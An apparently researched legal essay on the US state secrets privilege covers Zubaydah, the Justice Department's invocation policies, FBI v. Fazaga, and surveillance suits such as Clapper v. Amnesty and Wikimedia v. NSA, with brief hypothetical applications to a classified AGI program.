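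In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court reversed on both points. Justice Breyer wrote that an insider's confirmation can do harm that press reports do not. The CIA's director had explained in a sworn declaration that foreign intelligence services cooperate with the agency because they trust it to keep their cooperation secret. If the agency's own people confirmed Poland's role, other services might conclude that it could not keep its word. Breyer also accepted that the CIA's silence left "an important element of doubt" about what had been reported, as quoted in the newsletter Forever Wars' *Trust The CIA About What It Should Cover Up, Says Supreme Court*. He treated Mitchell and Jessen as effectively speaking for the CIA because they had worked directly for it and played a central part in the events.

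Zubaydah also had little need for the location, which weakened his position under the sliding scale in *Reynolds*. His lawyer had told the justices that he mainly wanted to know what had happened at the site, not where it was. Six justices voted to dismiss the request. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito, would have considered Zubaydah's need first and rejected the request on that ground alone, to preserve the "utmost deference" he said was due to the executive on national security.

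Justice Kagan agreed that the location was privileged, but would have let the trial judge separate it from evidence about how Zubaydah was treated. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sotomayor, went further, arguing that the Court should not pretend a secret was at stake when the events were two decades old and the government had long since declassified much of what happened. He added that even if the location needed protection, code words and other familiar precautions could keep it out of the testimony. The Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* (2022) also reports that he suspected the government wanted the case dismissed to impede the Polish investigation and avoid embarrassment.

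Gorsuch worried that deference would encourage abuse. He pointed to *Korematsu v. United States*, the 1944 decision upholding the internment of Japanese Americans, as a case in which officials had misused national security claims. He also warned, in a passage Courthouse News quotes, that loose classification standards tempt officials to hide mistakes and wrongdoing.

Breyer's argument about foreign partners is serious, and Kagan accepted it. Breyer's reason for ending the whole request is weaker, because Zubaydah had asked for a way to take the testimony without naming the country. The ruling was also limited. The Court described the dispute as a narrow one about evidence, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Court did not tell judges to stop separating secret material from harmless material.

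The two points on which the Ninth Circuit was reversed matter most for a classified AGI program. Press reports about the program would not defeat the privilege if officials had never confirmed them. An engineer at a private AI company could count as a government insider if she had worked closely enough on the program.

### The Justice Department's own rules

The Department of Justice must also agree to defend a department head's claim. Its *Policies and Procedures Governing Invocation of the State Secrets Privilege* (2009) allows this only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "significant harm" to national defense or foreign relations. Classification alone does not meet this standard, but the privilege can cover unclassified information if it is not public and the expected harm is significant.

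The policy forbids the department from defending a claim made to conceal a violation of the law, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition or delay the release of harmless information. An agency must submit a detailed declaration about the information and the harm from disclosing it. A senior official in charge of the litigation reviews the declaration and makes a recommendation, a committee then does the same, and the attorney general must personally approve the claim. If the privilege would keep a court from deciding a credible allegation of government wrongdoing, the department must refer the allegation to the agency's inspector general. When a suit against a secret program fails, that referral may be the plaintiff's only remaining route to an investigation. The department must also report periodically to Congress on the cases in which it invokes the privilege.

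It is hard to tell how much difference the policy made. The day after its release, government lawyers in *Horn v. Huddle*, a suit by a former drug enforcement agent, told an appeals court that their existing claim already complied with the policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). The group criticized the policy for leaving decisions about using the privilege with the executive branch.

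The Department of Justice's *Supplement to Policies and Procedures Governing Invocation of the State Secrets Privilege* (2022) reaffirmed the earlier policy and tightened its timetable. An agency should normally submit its request 40 days before the government must make the claim in court, and the attorney general should have at least 10 days to decide. Lawyers must keep checking that the claim is justified, and the agency head must confirm it again before the government defends it on appeal. *AG Garland Issues New Guidelines for Invocation of the State Secrets Privilege* (2022), from the privacy group EPIC, acknowledged the new safeguards but still called the privilege a threat to accountability unless Congress reforms it.

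Neither memorandum has an expiry date, but both state that they create no enforceable rights. A plaintiff therefore cannot defeat a privilege claim by showing that officials skipped a step, and an attorney general could withdraw the rules without asking a court. Outsiders can't easily tell how closely the department still follows the rules, because its recommendations and approvals are internal.

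### The deportation cases of 2025

Two disputes in 2025 were unusual tests of the privilege because the judges wanted the information to find out whether officials had obeyed court orders. On March 15 the government flew Venezuelan men to a prison in El Salvador under the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law. In *J.G.G. v. Trump*, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal trial court in Washington had ordered officials not to remove people under the act and had told the government's lawyer that any planes in the air should turn back. He then asked when the planes had taken off and landed and how many people they had carried.

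The government invoked the state secrets privilege on March 24. It argued that disclosing the details would expose how such operations work and make foreign governments less willing to cooperate. The CIA had made a similar argument about Poland in *Zubaydah*, but there the government had never confirmed the secret. In this case, Boasberg had pointed out before the formal claim that the secretary of state had himself publicized many details of the operation and that the government had not said the information was classified. The 2009 policy allowed the government to claim the privilege over unclassified information, but the lack of classification made the predicted harm harder to believe.

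Boasberg did not force the government to hand over the details. On April 16 he found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt, relying on what was already known about the flights. A divided appeals panel threw out that finding in August 2025, for reasons unrelated to the privilege.

*Abrego Garcia v. Noem* concerned a Maryland man whom the government had sent to El Salvador on the same day, despite an immigration judge's order against removing him there. Judge Paula Xinis ordered officials to facilitate his return, and the Supreme Court left that requirement in place. When she allowed his lawyers to investigate what officials had done to comply, the government claimed the state secrets privilege over some of the answers. At a hearing in May, she told the government's lawyers that their explanation had too little detail and amounted to asking her to take their word for it, but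 she gave them a chance to add more. She had not upheld the claim by June, when the government brought Abrego Garcia back to face criminal charges.

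## What happens to the case once the privilege is upheld

Neither judge in the deportation cases reached the question of what should happen to a lawsuit when a claim of privilege succeeds. With an ordinary privilege, such as the one that protects a client's letter to a lawyer, the court excludes the privileged evidence and the parties have to rely on the rest. Under that rule, the journalist who believes that an agency trained a secret model on her messages could not use the agency's training records. The agency could not use them either, even if they showed that it had never used her messages.

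Some courts let a case continue after upholding the privilege. In *Ellsberg v. Mitchell* (1983), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed a trial judge who had dismissed claims because of the privilege. But judges also dismiss whole cases, and Elsea and Liu identify three grounds for doing so: the plaintiff can't prove the claim without the secret evidence, the defendant can't use a defense that depends on it, or the secrets are so central to the dispute that any trial might expose them. The Supreme Court has not settled when dismissal is proper, so the outcome can depend on which appeals court's precedents bind the judge. Government lawyers sometimes argue all three grounds at once, as they did in a suit between private parties that the law firm Crowell & Moring describes in *Government Assertion of State Secrets Privilege in Private Party Litigation*.

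### From lost evidence to a lost case

A plaintiff has to make a prima facie case, which means presenting enough evidence on each part of the claim for a court to rule for her if the defendant offered nothing in reply. The leading example of a failure to do so is *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), in which opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the NSA's alleged interception of their international messages. The D.C. Circuit upheld the government's claim of privilege over the interceptions. The plaintiffs had some unclassified evidence that the CIA had targeted them, but without the privileged information they could not show that the NSA had intercepted their messages, and the court ended their surveillance claim.

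This ground for dismissal is the closest to ordinary law, since any plaintiff without enough evidence loses. Goitein, who directs the national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, accepts this in *The State Secrets Sidestep* but objects to the timing. Judges often dismiss before discovery, when nobody has yet identified the relevant evidence or separated out the secret part. At that stage a judge can only predict that the plaintiff will lack enough evidence, and the prediction usually comes from the government. Goitein points out that courts handle no other evidentiary privilege this way. The objection is strongest where a plaintiff might find other witnesses. It would have helped the plaintiffs in *Halkin* less, because only the government knew whose messages the NSA had collected.

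A valid-defense dismissal, by contrast, can defeat a plaintiff who has all the evidence she needs. In *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), a rejected FBI job applicant claimed that the bureau had turned him down because of his father's ties to socialist organizations, violating both men's First Amendment rights. The FBI answered that it had a lawful reason, but that the reason was a state secret. The D.C. Circuit read the FBI's explanation in camera and agreed that the reason was both lawful and privileged. At trial, a jury might have found discrimination only because the FBI could not reveal its actual reason, so the court dismissed the claim, and the applicant never learned the reason.

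Courts usually cite *Sterling v. Tenet* (2005) when they dismiss a case because secrets are too central to it. Jeffrey Sterling, a covert CIA officer, sued the agency for racial discrimination. Employees normally prove such a claim by comparing their assignments and evaluations with those of colleagues, and employers respond by explaining the differences. For a covert officer, those comparisons would reveal what the CIA does and how. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, concluded that the suit would inevitably center on the agency's methods and operations, and dismissed it.

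A judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia followed the same reasoning in *Abilt v. Central Intelligence Agency*. The plaintiff, who sued under a pseudonym because of his sensitive work, alleged race and disability discrimination, a hostile workplace and retaliation. After reading the public and classified filings, the judge found that privileged information was central to his claims. These cases are a bad sign for staff of a classified AGI program. Discrimination law would still apply to the program, but an engineer who sued under it might have to describe her work to show that her manager had treated her unfairly.

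Goitein regards this ground as the Totten bar under another name. It makes no practical difference to Sterling whether his suit fails because its subject is secret or because secrets would surely come up at trial. *Reynolds* requires a formal claim of privilege, which he can contest, while the Totten bar does not. But this protects him little if the judge then accepts the government's prediction of how a trial would go.

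Judges who dismiss a case on any of these grounds know the result is severe. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), the Ninth Circuit still considered dismissal the less harsh course, because it denies one person a remedy to protect everyone's security.

### How good must a secret defense be?

In *Molerio*, the judges had read the secret reason and found the defense sound. Courts disagree about whether a judge must always review the defense this way before dismissing a case, or whether a possible defense is enough.

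Judge Royce Lamberth gave the stricter answer in *Horn v. Huddle*. Richard Horn alleged that the government had illegally wiretapped his phone in 1993, while he was serving in Burma as a drug enforcement agent. He asked the court to borrow the procedures that let judges handle classified evidence in criminal trials. Lamberth refused and dismissed the case in 2004. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he reasoned that the privilege was absolute and that adopting those procedures would make it less than absolute.

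On appeal, in *In re Sealed Case* (2007), the D.C. Circuit revived part of the suit. It held that a defense must be "meritorious" and not merely "colorable" (plausible on its face). The court said it would be "manifestly unfair" to the plaintiff to presume that the privilege was concealing a valid defense. A judge who follows this decision must examine the secret evidence and decide whether the defense would succeed.

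Those who think a plausible defense is enough for dismissal can cite *General Dynamics*. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to help either side of the A-12 dispute because liability depended on a "plausible" defense that the parties could not litigate safely. But the Court explained that it was shaping a remedy for a government contract, not applying the rule of evidence from *Reynolds*. Horn also had no chance to bargain over the risk that secrecy would block the case, as a defense contractor can.

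The stricter test has a clear advantage because the judge reads the evidence before deciding whether the defense is sound. Otherwise, a plaintiff with a winning case can lose because the government described a defense that would have failed. If the defense is sound, the plaintiff would have lost in an open trial anyway. But a judge who decides whether a secret defense is sound comes close to deciding the whole case on evidence that the plaintiff has not seen and cannot rebut, and is likely to overrate the defense after hearing only one side. A refusal to dismiss can also suggest that the secret files contain no good answer to the plaintiff's allegations.

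These problems are real, but the more lenient test doesn't cure the unfairness to the plaintiff, who is no better able to reply, and it makes the judge's decision less informed. The risk of revealing secret information is a better argument for the test, although a judge could reduce that risk by keeping the reasons for a ruling under seal.

One case suggests that it matters whether the judge reads the documents. In *Mohamed v. Holder*, a suit over the government's No Fly List, Attorney General Eric Holder formally claimed the privilege and the government asked for dismissal. Judge Anthony Trenga ordered the government to give him the disputed documents to read in camera, which it did after initially resisting. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case*, Trenga found that what the government had presented so far did not justify stopping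 the case.

Goitein would abolish valid-defense dismissal. If the privilege were really a rule of evidence, the defendant would have to proceed without the secret material and might sometimes have to pay for a wrong it did not commit. Under the present practice, the plaintiff always bears the loss. Goitein thinks this is hardest to justify when the defendant is the government, because it can choose between keeping the secret and using the defense. A private company has a better case for dismissal, because otherwise the government's decision would deprive it of its defense.

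The US Court of Federal Claims, which hears patent claims against the government, took the opposite view from Goitein in *Zoltek Corporation v. USA* (2009). Zoltek, a patent owner, asked the court to strike a defense after the government had withheld secret evidence. The court refused, reasoning that the government should not suffer for protecting the nation's safety and that striking the defense would expand the government's liability beyond what Congress had agreed to. It added that Zoltek could drop its suit if it feared for its patent, but conceded that this option was "not very attractive".

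Nobody knows how these rules would work in a claim under the APA, which a judge normally decides on the agency's own file. Elsea and Liu illustrate the problem with a suit by Kaspersky Lab, a cybersecurity company. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove the company's software from their systems. The department said it had based the order on unclassified information but had also reviewed classified information that supported the order. Kaspersky argued that the order was arbitrary and lacked adequate evidence.

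The courts never ruled on that argument because Congress had separately banned the software by statute, so canceling the order would not have helped the company. Suppose the government had claimed the privilege over the classified part of the file. A judge might decide that nobody can fairly review the decision without the full file, and send the matter back to the agency to decide again. Or the judge might follow *Molerio* and dismiss the suit, because the agency had lost the evidence that justified its order. An AI company would face the same uncertainty if the government barred it from contracts on partly secret grounds.

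### The informant in the mosques

*FBI v. Fazaga* has raised nearly all of these questions without settling them. In 2006 and 2007 the FBI paid Craig Monteilh to gather information about Muslims in Orange County, California, as part of a counterterrorism investigation called Operation Flex. Monteilh presented himself as a convert to Islam and secretly recorded people he met at mosques. When he began to talk about violence, alarmed worshippers reported him to the FBI.

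Yassir Fazaga, Ali Malik and Yasser AbdelRahim sued in 2011, alleging that the FBI had collected information on them indiscriminately and only because they were Muslims. Much of their evidence came from Monteilh, who had fallen out with the bureau and described the instructions he said its agents had given him.

The government claimed the privilege over, among other things, its reasons for investigating particular people. Those reasons mattered because if the FBI had grounds to suspect someone of terrorism, it would have a defense, much as it did in *Molerio*, to the charge that it had targeted him for his religion. In 2012 the trial judge upheld the claim after considering officials' declarations but not the underlying evidence. He agreed that even defending the suit could expose secrets and dismissed most of it.

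The Ninth Circuit reversed in 2019. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 statute on spying inside the United States, judges must examine secret surveillance files privately and decide whether the surveillance was lawful. The Ninth Circuit held that this procedure displaced the privilege in cases about electronic surveillance. The court reasoned that Congress could do this because the privilege is fundamentally a rule of evidence made by judges, despite its "constitutional overtones" (quoted in *Update on State Secrets Litigation Under the Trump Administration*, an article from the law firm Wiley).

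The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in March 2022, holding that FISA does not displace the privilege. The statute does not mention the privilege, which the Court took as strong evidence that Congress had left it alone. The Court also saw no conflict between the FISA procedure and the privilege. Under FISA, a judge asks whether the surveillance was legal and can grant no relief if it was. A judge considering the privilege asks whether disclosure would be dangerous, and can order the government to disclose harmless evidence even if it was lawfully obtained. The attorney general starts the FISA procedure, while the head of any department that controls the information can claim the privilege.

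Goitein calls this reasoning incoherent, since the Court treated the differences between the procedures as proof that they don't clash. She has a point, because FISA has the judge use the secret file to decide the case, while the privilege removes it from the case. The judge still has to know which rule to follow. The Court also declined to decide whether FISA's procedure applies when a private person sues the government, or whether the trial judge had been right to dismiss. Fazaga said afterwards that the plaintiffs "live to fight another day", Good Morning America reported.

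The case went back to the Ninth Circuit, which ruled for the plaintiffs again on December 20, 2024. This time Judge Marsha Berzon, in *Reversal of State-Secrets Dismissal* (2024), accepted that the government had properly claimed the privilege. But the court found dismissal premature because the government had not shown that losing the secret evidence would deprive it of a valid defense, or that continuing the case would put secrets at unacceptable risk.

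According to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026), the government asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a trial judge must use privileged information to rule on the merits before dismissing a claim to which that information offers a defense. It argued that privileged evidence should be removed from the case and that judges should not be "affirmatively" using it to decide who wins. This argument is awkward for the government because evidence removed from a case ordinarily helps neither side. The government wanted the secret evidence to count as a reason for dismissal, but objected to a judge checking whether it supported a defense.

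The US Supreme Court scheduled the case for nine private conferences between January and early April, according to the docket in *No. 25-430*. On April 6, 2026, in *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2026), the Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment without answering the question. It sent the case back to the trial court to reconsider the motion to dismiss in light of "recent factual developments".

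The government told the justices that Monteilh had taken back his statements that the FBI targeted people for their religion. By its account, he now says he orchestrated the lawsuit as revenge on the bureau for letting him be arrested and imprisoned after his role in Operation Flex ended. The government argues that the plaintiffs cannot support their claim of religious targeting without him.

If the trial judge agrees, the suit could fail for the same reason as *Halkin*, and nobody would have to decide how good the FBI's secret defense is. But it is not obvious that the judge should agree. Monteilh has now given two incompatible accounts, each with a motive to hurt or please the FBI, and courts normally decide at trial which version of a witness's story is true. The episode also shows how fragile such cases are, because the privilege had closed the FBI's files and left the plaintiffs heavily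 dependent on one unreliable man.

The plaintiffs' lawyers presented the order as a success. Mohammad Tajsar of the ACLU of Southern California said that the government's attempt to have the case dismissed "did not work". CAIR, a Muslim civil rights group, also emphasized that the case would go on. The case does continue, but the order also erased the ruling that had put the burden on the government to justify dismissal. The Supreme Court issued its formal judgment on May 8. The suit is now fifteen years old, and no court has decided whether Operation Flex broke the law.

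### A suit over object-identification software

In 2026, a court dismissed a long suit against the government by a technology company, Geospatial Technology Associates, because the privilege kept the government from presenting a defense and because continuing the case risked exposing secrets. The company held the rights to software that its president, William Basener, had invented to find objects in images. The software scores every pixel by how closely it matches a target, such as a particular material. It then picks out regions around the highest-scoring pixels, scores each region as a possible object, attaches its location and ranks the results so that an analyst can look at the most promising objects first.

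Geospatial Technology Associates sued the government in March 2016 for infringing its patent and copyright. Anyone who accuses the government of using a patented invention without permission must sue in the Court of Federal Claims and can ask only for money (Griggsby, 2020, *Geospatial Technology Associates, LLC v. United States*). The company accused at least 22 agencies, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Army, the Air Force and Los Alamos National Laboratory, and named at least eight software packages. Judge Lydia Griggsby dismissed the claims against some of the agencies because the complaint did not explain how each had infringed, which is hard for an outsider to do when the software runs on classified systems.

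In *Geospatial Technology Associates, LLC v. USA*, the privilege came up several years into the suit. In January 2021 the judge gave the government 59 more days to decide whether to claim it, and the company objected (Griggsby, 2021). The government later claimed it successfully over information about intelligence capabilities, research, software functions, military systems and geospatial data.

The court let the case continue at that point and spent several years trying to keep the secrets out while preserving the rest of the dispute, some of which had little to do with secrets. The government argued that Basener had written the code while working for it as a contractor, in 2007 and 2008 or in early 2010, which would have barred the copyright claim. Basener's company offered evidence that he had written the crucial part in July 2009, between the two jobs. In May 2024 the court refused to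 throw the claims out, saying the issues "must be addressed at trial", according to Crowell & Moring's *Contractor’s Copyright Infringement Claims Raise Issues That “Must be Addressed at Trial”* (2024).

The case did not go to trial. According to Morgan Lewis' *From Critical Materials to Bid Protests* (2026), the court concluded that the government would be severely constrained in presenting its defenses and that a trial would create an unacceptable risk of disclosure. The law firm does not think the decision changed the legal standard. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* says only that the government escaped the lawsuit.

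The dismissal was much more careful than the kind Goitein criticizes, since it followed ten years of litigation and a serious effort to separate the secrets from the rest. For the company, the extra care mostly meant extra expense. An open court could determine when Basener wrote his code, but not whether the agencies' software copied it, because that depends on how the software works, which is secret. An AI company that believed a classified AGI program had taken its training methods would have the same difficulty. It could prove that it had invented them and still have no usable evidence of what the program did.

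### How often the privilege ends a case

Researchers have found it easier to count privilege claims than to count the lawsuits those claims end. The Los Angeles Times' counts of claims up to 1994, for example, do not include outcomes.

In *State Secrets and the Limits of National Security Litigation* (2007), law professor Robert Chesney concluded that published court opinions did not show the Bush administration using the privilege more often than its predecessors or in unprecedented kinds of cases. This method misses suits that the parties settled or abandoned before a judge published an opinion. Yearly totals are also hard to compare because the number of claims depends on how many people sue over secret programs. A government that starts a controversial program will claim the privilege more often even if its policy on when to claim it has not changed.

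Laura Donohue's *The Shadow of State Secrets* (2010) examined court records beyond published opinions. This wider search brings in more ordinary commercial disputes, and Elsea and Liu cite Donohue for the observation that contractors seem to have tried, improperly, to claim the privilege on their own. Researchers must also decide what counts as a state secrets case, such as whether to include one in which a party raised the privilege but the government never formally claimed it.

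Unlike Chesney, Goitein reports a marked rise in claims after the attacks of September 11, 2001, citing a 2015 empirical study by Daniel Cassman. Both could be right for the periods and sources they used. Goitein also doubts that the Justice Department's 2009 policy reduced the number of dismissals. The department reviewed its pending cases under the new rules and kept making the previous administration's arguments in every one.

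Any percentage of cases "ended by the privilege" depends heavily on when the researcher looks and what they count. *Fazaga* would have counted as a dismissal in 2012, a reversal in 2019 and an open case today. For five years, the software suit would have counted as one that had survived a successful claim of privilege. *Reynolds* counts as a victory for the government, although the widows still got a settlement. A count of court cases also omits people who never sued because a lawyer told them how such suits usually end.

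## Surveillance suits and the problem of proving one was a target

People who think the government has spied on them have trouble suing over it. They usually have to prove that the government intercepted their messages, because that is the injury that would give them standing, and people rarely notice when someone copies their messages. The government has the records, but it can claim the state secrets privilege over whether it intercepted any particular person's messages. Without proof of interception, the plaintiff has no standing, and the court never decides whether the surveillance was lawful. The opponents of the Vietnam War who sued in *Halkin v. Helms* lost in much this way.

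### The "certainly impending" test

In July 2008 Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Traditional FISA surveillance requires approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which rules in secret. The government must show probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 let intelligence agencies choose foreign targets abroad and collect their communications without a warrant, under general procedures that the FISC approved once a year. The agencies could not target Americans, but they could keep an American's half of a conversation with a target. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, though collection continues under a one-year approval from March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

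Lawyers, journalists and human rights organizations sued on the day Section 702 became law. They regularly spoke to people abroad whom the government was likely to watch, such as the relatives of Guantanamo prisoners. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and nearby states, held that an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception gave them standing. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013).

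Justice Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs' fear, he thought, rested on five guesses: that the government would target their contacts, that it would use Section 702 rather than another power, that the FISC would approve, that the interception would succeed, and that it would catch the plaintiffs' own conversations. In a footnote he conceded that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, but said the plaintiffs fell short of that too. Nor could they rely on the money they had spent avoiding surveillance, for instance by traveling to meet people in person, because then anyone could create standing by spending money.

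Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought interception was about as likely as most future events that common sense predicts. The government had already intercepted some 10,000 phone calls and 20,000 emails involving a client of one plaintiff, the lawyer Scott McKay. Breyer is more persuasive about probability. Alito's point about FISC approval is especially weak, because the government could not run the program without that approval. His point about which power the government would use is harder to dismiss, because the plaintiffs were challenging a single statute and the government had intercepted the communications of McKay's client under older ones, though only the government could say which power it was using.

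At oral argument, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs. Alito rejected this in another footnote. He wrote that the plaintiffs had to prove standing, and that a terrorist could sue just to find out whether he was a target, because he could infer the answer from whether the judge dismissed the case. This is a good argument against confirming that the government is watching a particular person, but it is weaker when a plaintiff says that the government copies everyone's messages.

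The plaintiffs also warned that if they lacked standing, nobody could ever challenge Section 702. Alito replied that this was untrue and would not justify finding standing even if it were true. The FISC reviewed the government's procedures, and a communications company could contest an order to assist. Above all, if the government meant to use evidence "obtained or derived" from Section 702 surveillance against someone in court, it had to notify that person, who could then challenge the surveillance. If prosecutors used such evidence against a lawyer's foreign client, the lawyer might gain standing too.

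Solicitor General Donald Verrilli had given the justices the same assurance about notice, but prosecutors were not telling defendants when Section 702 surveillance had led to other evidence against them. In a statement on a later case, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU 2026) says the Justice Department reversed course only after its policy of concealment came to light. The first defendant to be notified was told in October 2013, eight months after the Supreme Court's decision.

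### Suits with better evidence

Three other groups of plaintiffs had much more than a reasonable fear. All of them still lost in the end.

| Suit | Filed | Main evidence of surveillance | How it ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clapper v. Amnesty* | July 2008 | Regular contact with likely targets | No standing, February 2013 | 4½ years |
| *Al-Haramain v. Bush* (later *v. Obama*) | February 2006 | A classified document disclosed by mistake, then officials' public statements | Government immune from damages, August 2012 | 6½ years |
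| *Jewel v. NSA* | September 2008 | A technician's account of equipment at AT&T | No usable proof of standing; Supreme Court review denied, June 2022 | Nearly 14 years |
| *Wikimedia v. NSA* | March 2015 | A declassified FISC opinion and expert testimony | Dismissed because of the privilege; Supreme Court review denied, February 2023 | Nearly 8 years |

The Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation was a Muslim charity in Oregon whose assets the Treasury Department had frozen. In August 2004 the department accidentally gave the charity's lawyers a top secret document, which the FBI soon retrieved. After newspapers revealed in December 2005 that President Bush had authorized wiretapping without warrants, the charity and two of its lawyers sued. They said the document showed that the government had listened to their calls.

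In 2007 the Ninth Circuit held that the Totten bar did not apply, because officials had said so much about the wiretapping program in public. It also held that the document was privileged, and that the lawyers could not describe it from memory, even in a sealed statement to the judge. The appeals judges had read the document, so everyone involved in the case knew what it showed about surveillance of the plaintiffs, but the court still had to treat surveillance as unproved.

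The charity then won for a while. Judge Vaughn Walker ruled that FISA displaced the privilege if the plaintiffs could first show from public sources that the government had probably spied on them. They found a 2007 speech in which an FBI official said surveillance had helped build the case against the charity. In March 2010 Walker held that the government had wiretapped the plaintiffs illegally, because it would not show that it had a warrant. He later awarded the two lawyers $20,400 each, plus about $2.5 million in legal fees.

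The Ninth Circuit reversed in 2012 without deciding whether the wiretapping was legal. It held that Congress had allowed people to sue the government for misusing information obtained through surveillance, but had not clearly allowed them to seek damages for the collection itself. The Supreme Court later held in *FBI v. Fazaga* that FISA does not displace the state secrets privilege, contrary to Walker's reasoning.

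*Jewel* began with Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician. He had company documents describing equipment in a San Francisco building that split the light in fiber-optic cables and sent a copy of the traffic to a locked room, and he believed the NSA was behind it. AT&T customers sued with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Walker dismissed the suit in 2010 because the alleged harm was so widely shared. The Ninth Circuit revived it the next year, reasoning that an injury can be concrete even if millions of people suffer it.

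Another judge, Jeffrey White, ended the suit in 2019. He found that Klein could describe the cables but had no personal knowledge of what happened to the data inside the room. White also declined to rely on leaked documents that the government had not authenticated. After reading the government's classified evidence privately, he concluded that ruling on whether the plaintiffs had standing would itself expose secrets. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in a short, unpublished decision in 2021, holding that the plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence of an injury.

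### Wikimedia and the international cables

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, came closer than anyone to proving from public information that it had been surveilled. It challenged Upstream, a program in which the NSA makes telecommunications companies help it collect messages from the internet's main cables. The NSA picks "selectors", such as a target's email address, and scans the traffic for them. Wikimedia argued that its communications crossed every cable carrying internet traffic into and out of the United States, that the NSA was monitoring at least one of those cables, and that the NSA copied everything on a cable it monitored. If all three were true, the NSA had to be copying some of Wikimedia's communications, whoever its targets were.

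Eight other organizations, including Amnesty, originally sued alongside Wikimedia. They argued that the NSA must be intercepting nearly all international text messages because it had every incentive to do so. In 2017 the Fourth Circuit dismissed their claims as too speculative but let Wikimedia's proceed, mostly because Wikimedia had so much traffic that it didn't have to guess which cables the NSA had chosen.

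Wikimedia then had to support its allegations with evidence. The government did not dispute the first step. For the second, Wikimedia relied on a declassified 2011 FISC opinion, which recorded a government concession that the NSA "will acquire" certain messages if they travel through "an international Internet link" that it is monitoring. An NSA witness confirmed that the sentence was accurate but said the meaning of "international Internet link" was classified. In *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency* (2021), Judge Albert Diaz of the Fourth Circuit wrote that the phrase could conceivably be code for something else, but that a reasonable person would take it to mean a cable between countries.

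Experts for the two sides disputed the third step. Henning Schulzrinne, for the government, said that the NSA could in theory program a company's router to copy traffic only from selected internet addresses, and so skip Wikimedia's. He did not know what the NSA actually did. Scott Bradner, for Wikimedia, agreed that such selective copying was technically possible but thought it unlikely, because the NSA would have to put its own device at the core of a company's network or tell the company's staff which addresses interested it, and the filtering might overload the router. He thought it would be simpler and more discreet to split the light in the cable, copy everything and filter afterwards.

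The trial judge refused to consider Bradner's opinion about what the NSA was likely to do, and ruled for the government. The Fourth Circuit found that the judge was wrong about standing. It reasoned that if the NSA "will acquire" any relevant message on a monitored cable, one can reasonably infer that it copies the whole stream. Wikimedia therefore had enough evidence for a trial on whether the NSA was copying its messages.

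The court dismissed the suit anyway. Diaz reasoned that the government could not contest Wikimedia's account without revealing how Upstream works and where it operates, facts it had properly claimed as privileged. The Georgetown Free Speech Project records the decision as two to one, but the majorities on standing and privilege were different. Judge Diana Motz agreed with Diaz that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing, while Judge Allison Rushing agreed with him that the privilege ended the case.

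Motz dissented from the dismissal. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. court upholds dismissal of lawsuit against NSA on 'state secrets' grounds* quotes her calling the ruling a "sweeping proposition" because it allowed dismissal after minimal review even if the government's defenses rested on far-fetched hypotheticals. Schulzrinne's testimony is a fair example of what worried her, since nobody had said that the NSA did filter out Wikimedia's traffic, only that it could have. Under the D.C. Circuit's stricter rule in *In re Sealed Case*, a judge would have had to decide whether the defense was valid. The Wikimedia Foundation asked the Supreme Court to decide whether *Reynolds* allows such dismissals and, if so, under what standard, but the Court declined to hear the case.

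Alito's worry about a terrorist who sues to learn whether he is a target doesn't fit these facts. If the NSA copies everything on a cable, an adversary who learns that it copied Wikimedia's messages learns nothing about whom it is watching. The government had a better argument for keeping its methods secret. An adversary who knew which kinds of cable the NSA tapped, and whether it filtered before or after copying, might be able to route messages around it. That is a reason to withhold the technical details, but a weaker reason to leave the legality of copying everyone's traffic undecided, since officials had already published a good deal about how the program worked.

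### Cases in which courts did rule

In June 2013 newspapers published a FISC order, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required Verizon Business to hand over daily records of all its customers' calls. The records showed who had called whom and for how long, but not what they said. The government confirmed that the order was genuine. The ACLU, a Verizon Business customer, sued within a week.

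The government argued that the ACLU lacked standing unless it could show that an official had looked at its records. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit disagreed. The plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty* could only speculate that the government would take their communications, but the government had undoubtedly taken the ACLU's records, and the court considered that an injury in itself. The court then reached the merits and held that the Patriot Act did not authorize the bulk program. The act let the government obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, and the court held that this did not cover collecting everyone's records in case they later proved useful. The court left the constitutional question open and did not order an immediate halt. Congress voted to end the program the following month.

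The lawyer Larry Klayman, who also challenged the same program, persuaded a trial judge in 2013 that it was probably unconstitutional. In August 2015 the D.C. Circuit threw out the resulting injunction because he was a customer of Verizon Wireless and the leaked order covered only Verizon Business. He won a new injunction that November, shortly before the program shut down, but only after adding a plaintiff who used Verizon Business.

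*United States v. Moalin* (2020) concerned the same phone records but began as a prosecution. In 2013 a jury in San Diego convicted Basaaly Moalin and three other Somali immigrants of sending money to the militant group al-Shabaab. The defendants did not know that the phone records program had played a part in their case. After Snowden's disclosures, officials defending the program told Congress that it had helped them find Moalin, and his lawyers asked for a new trial.

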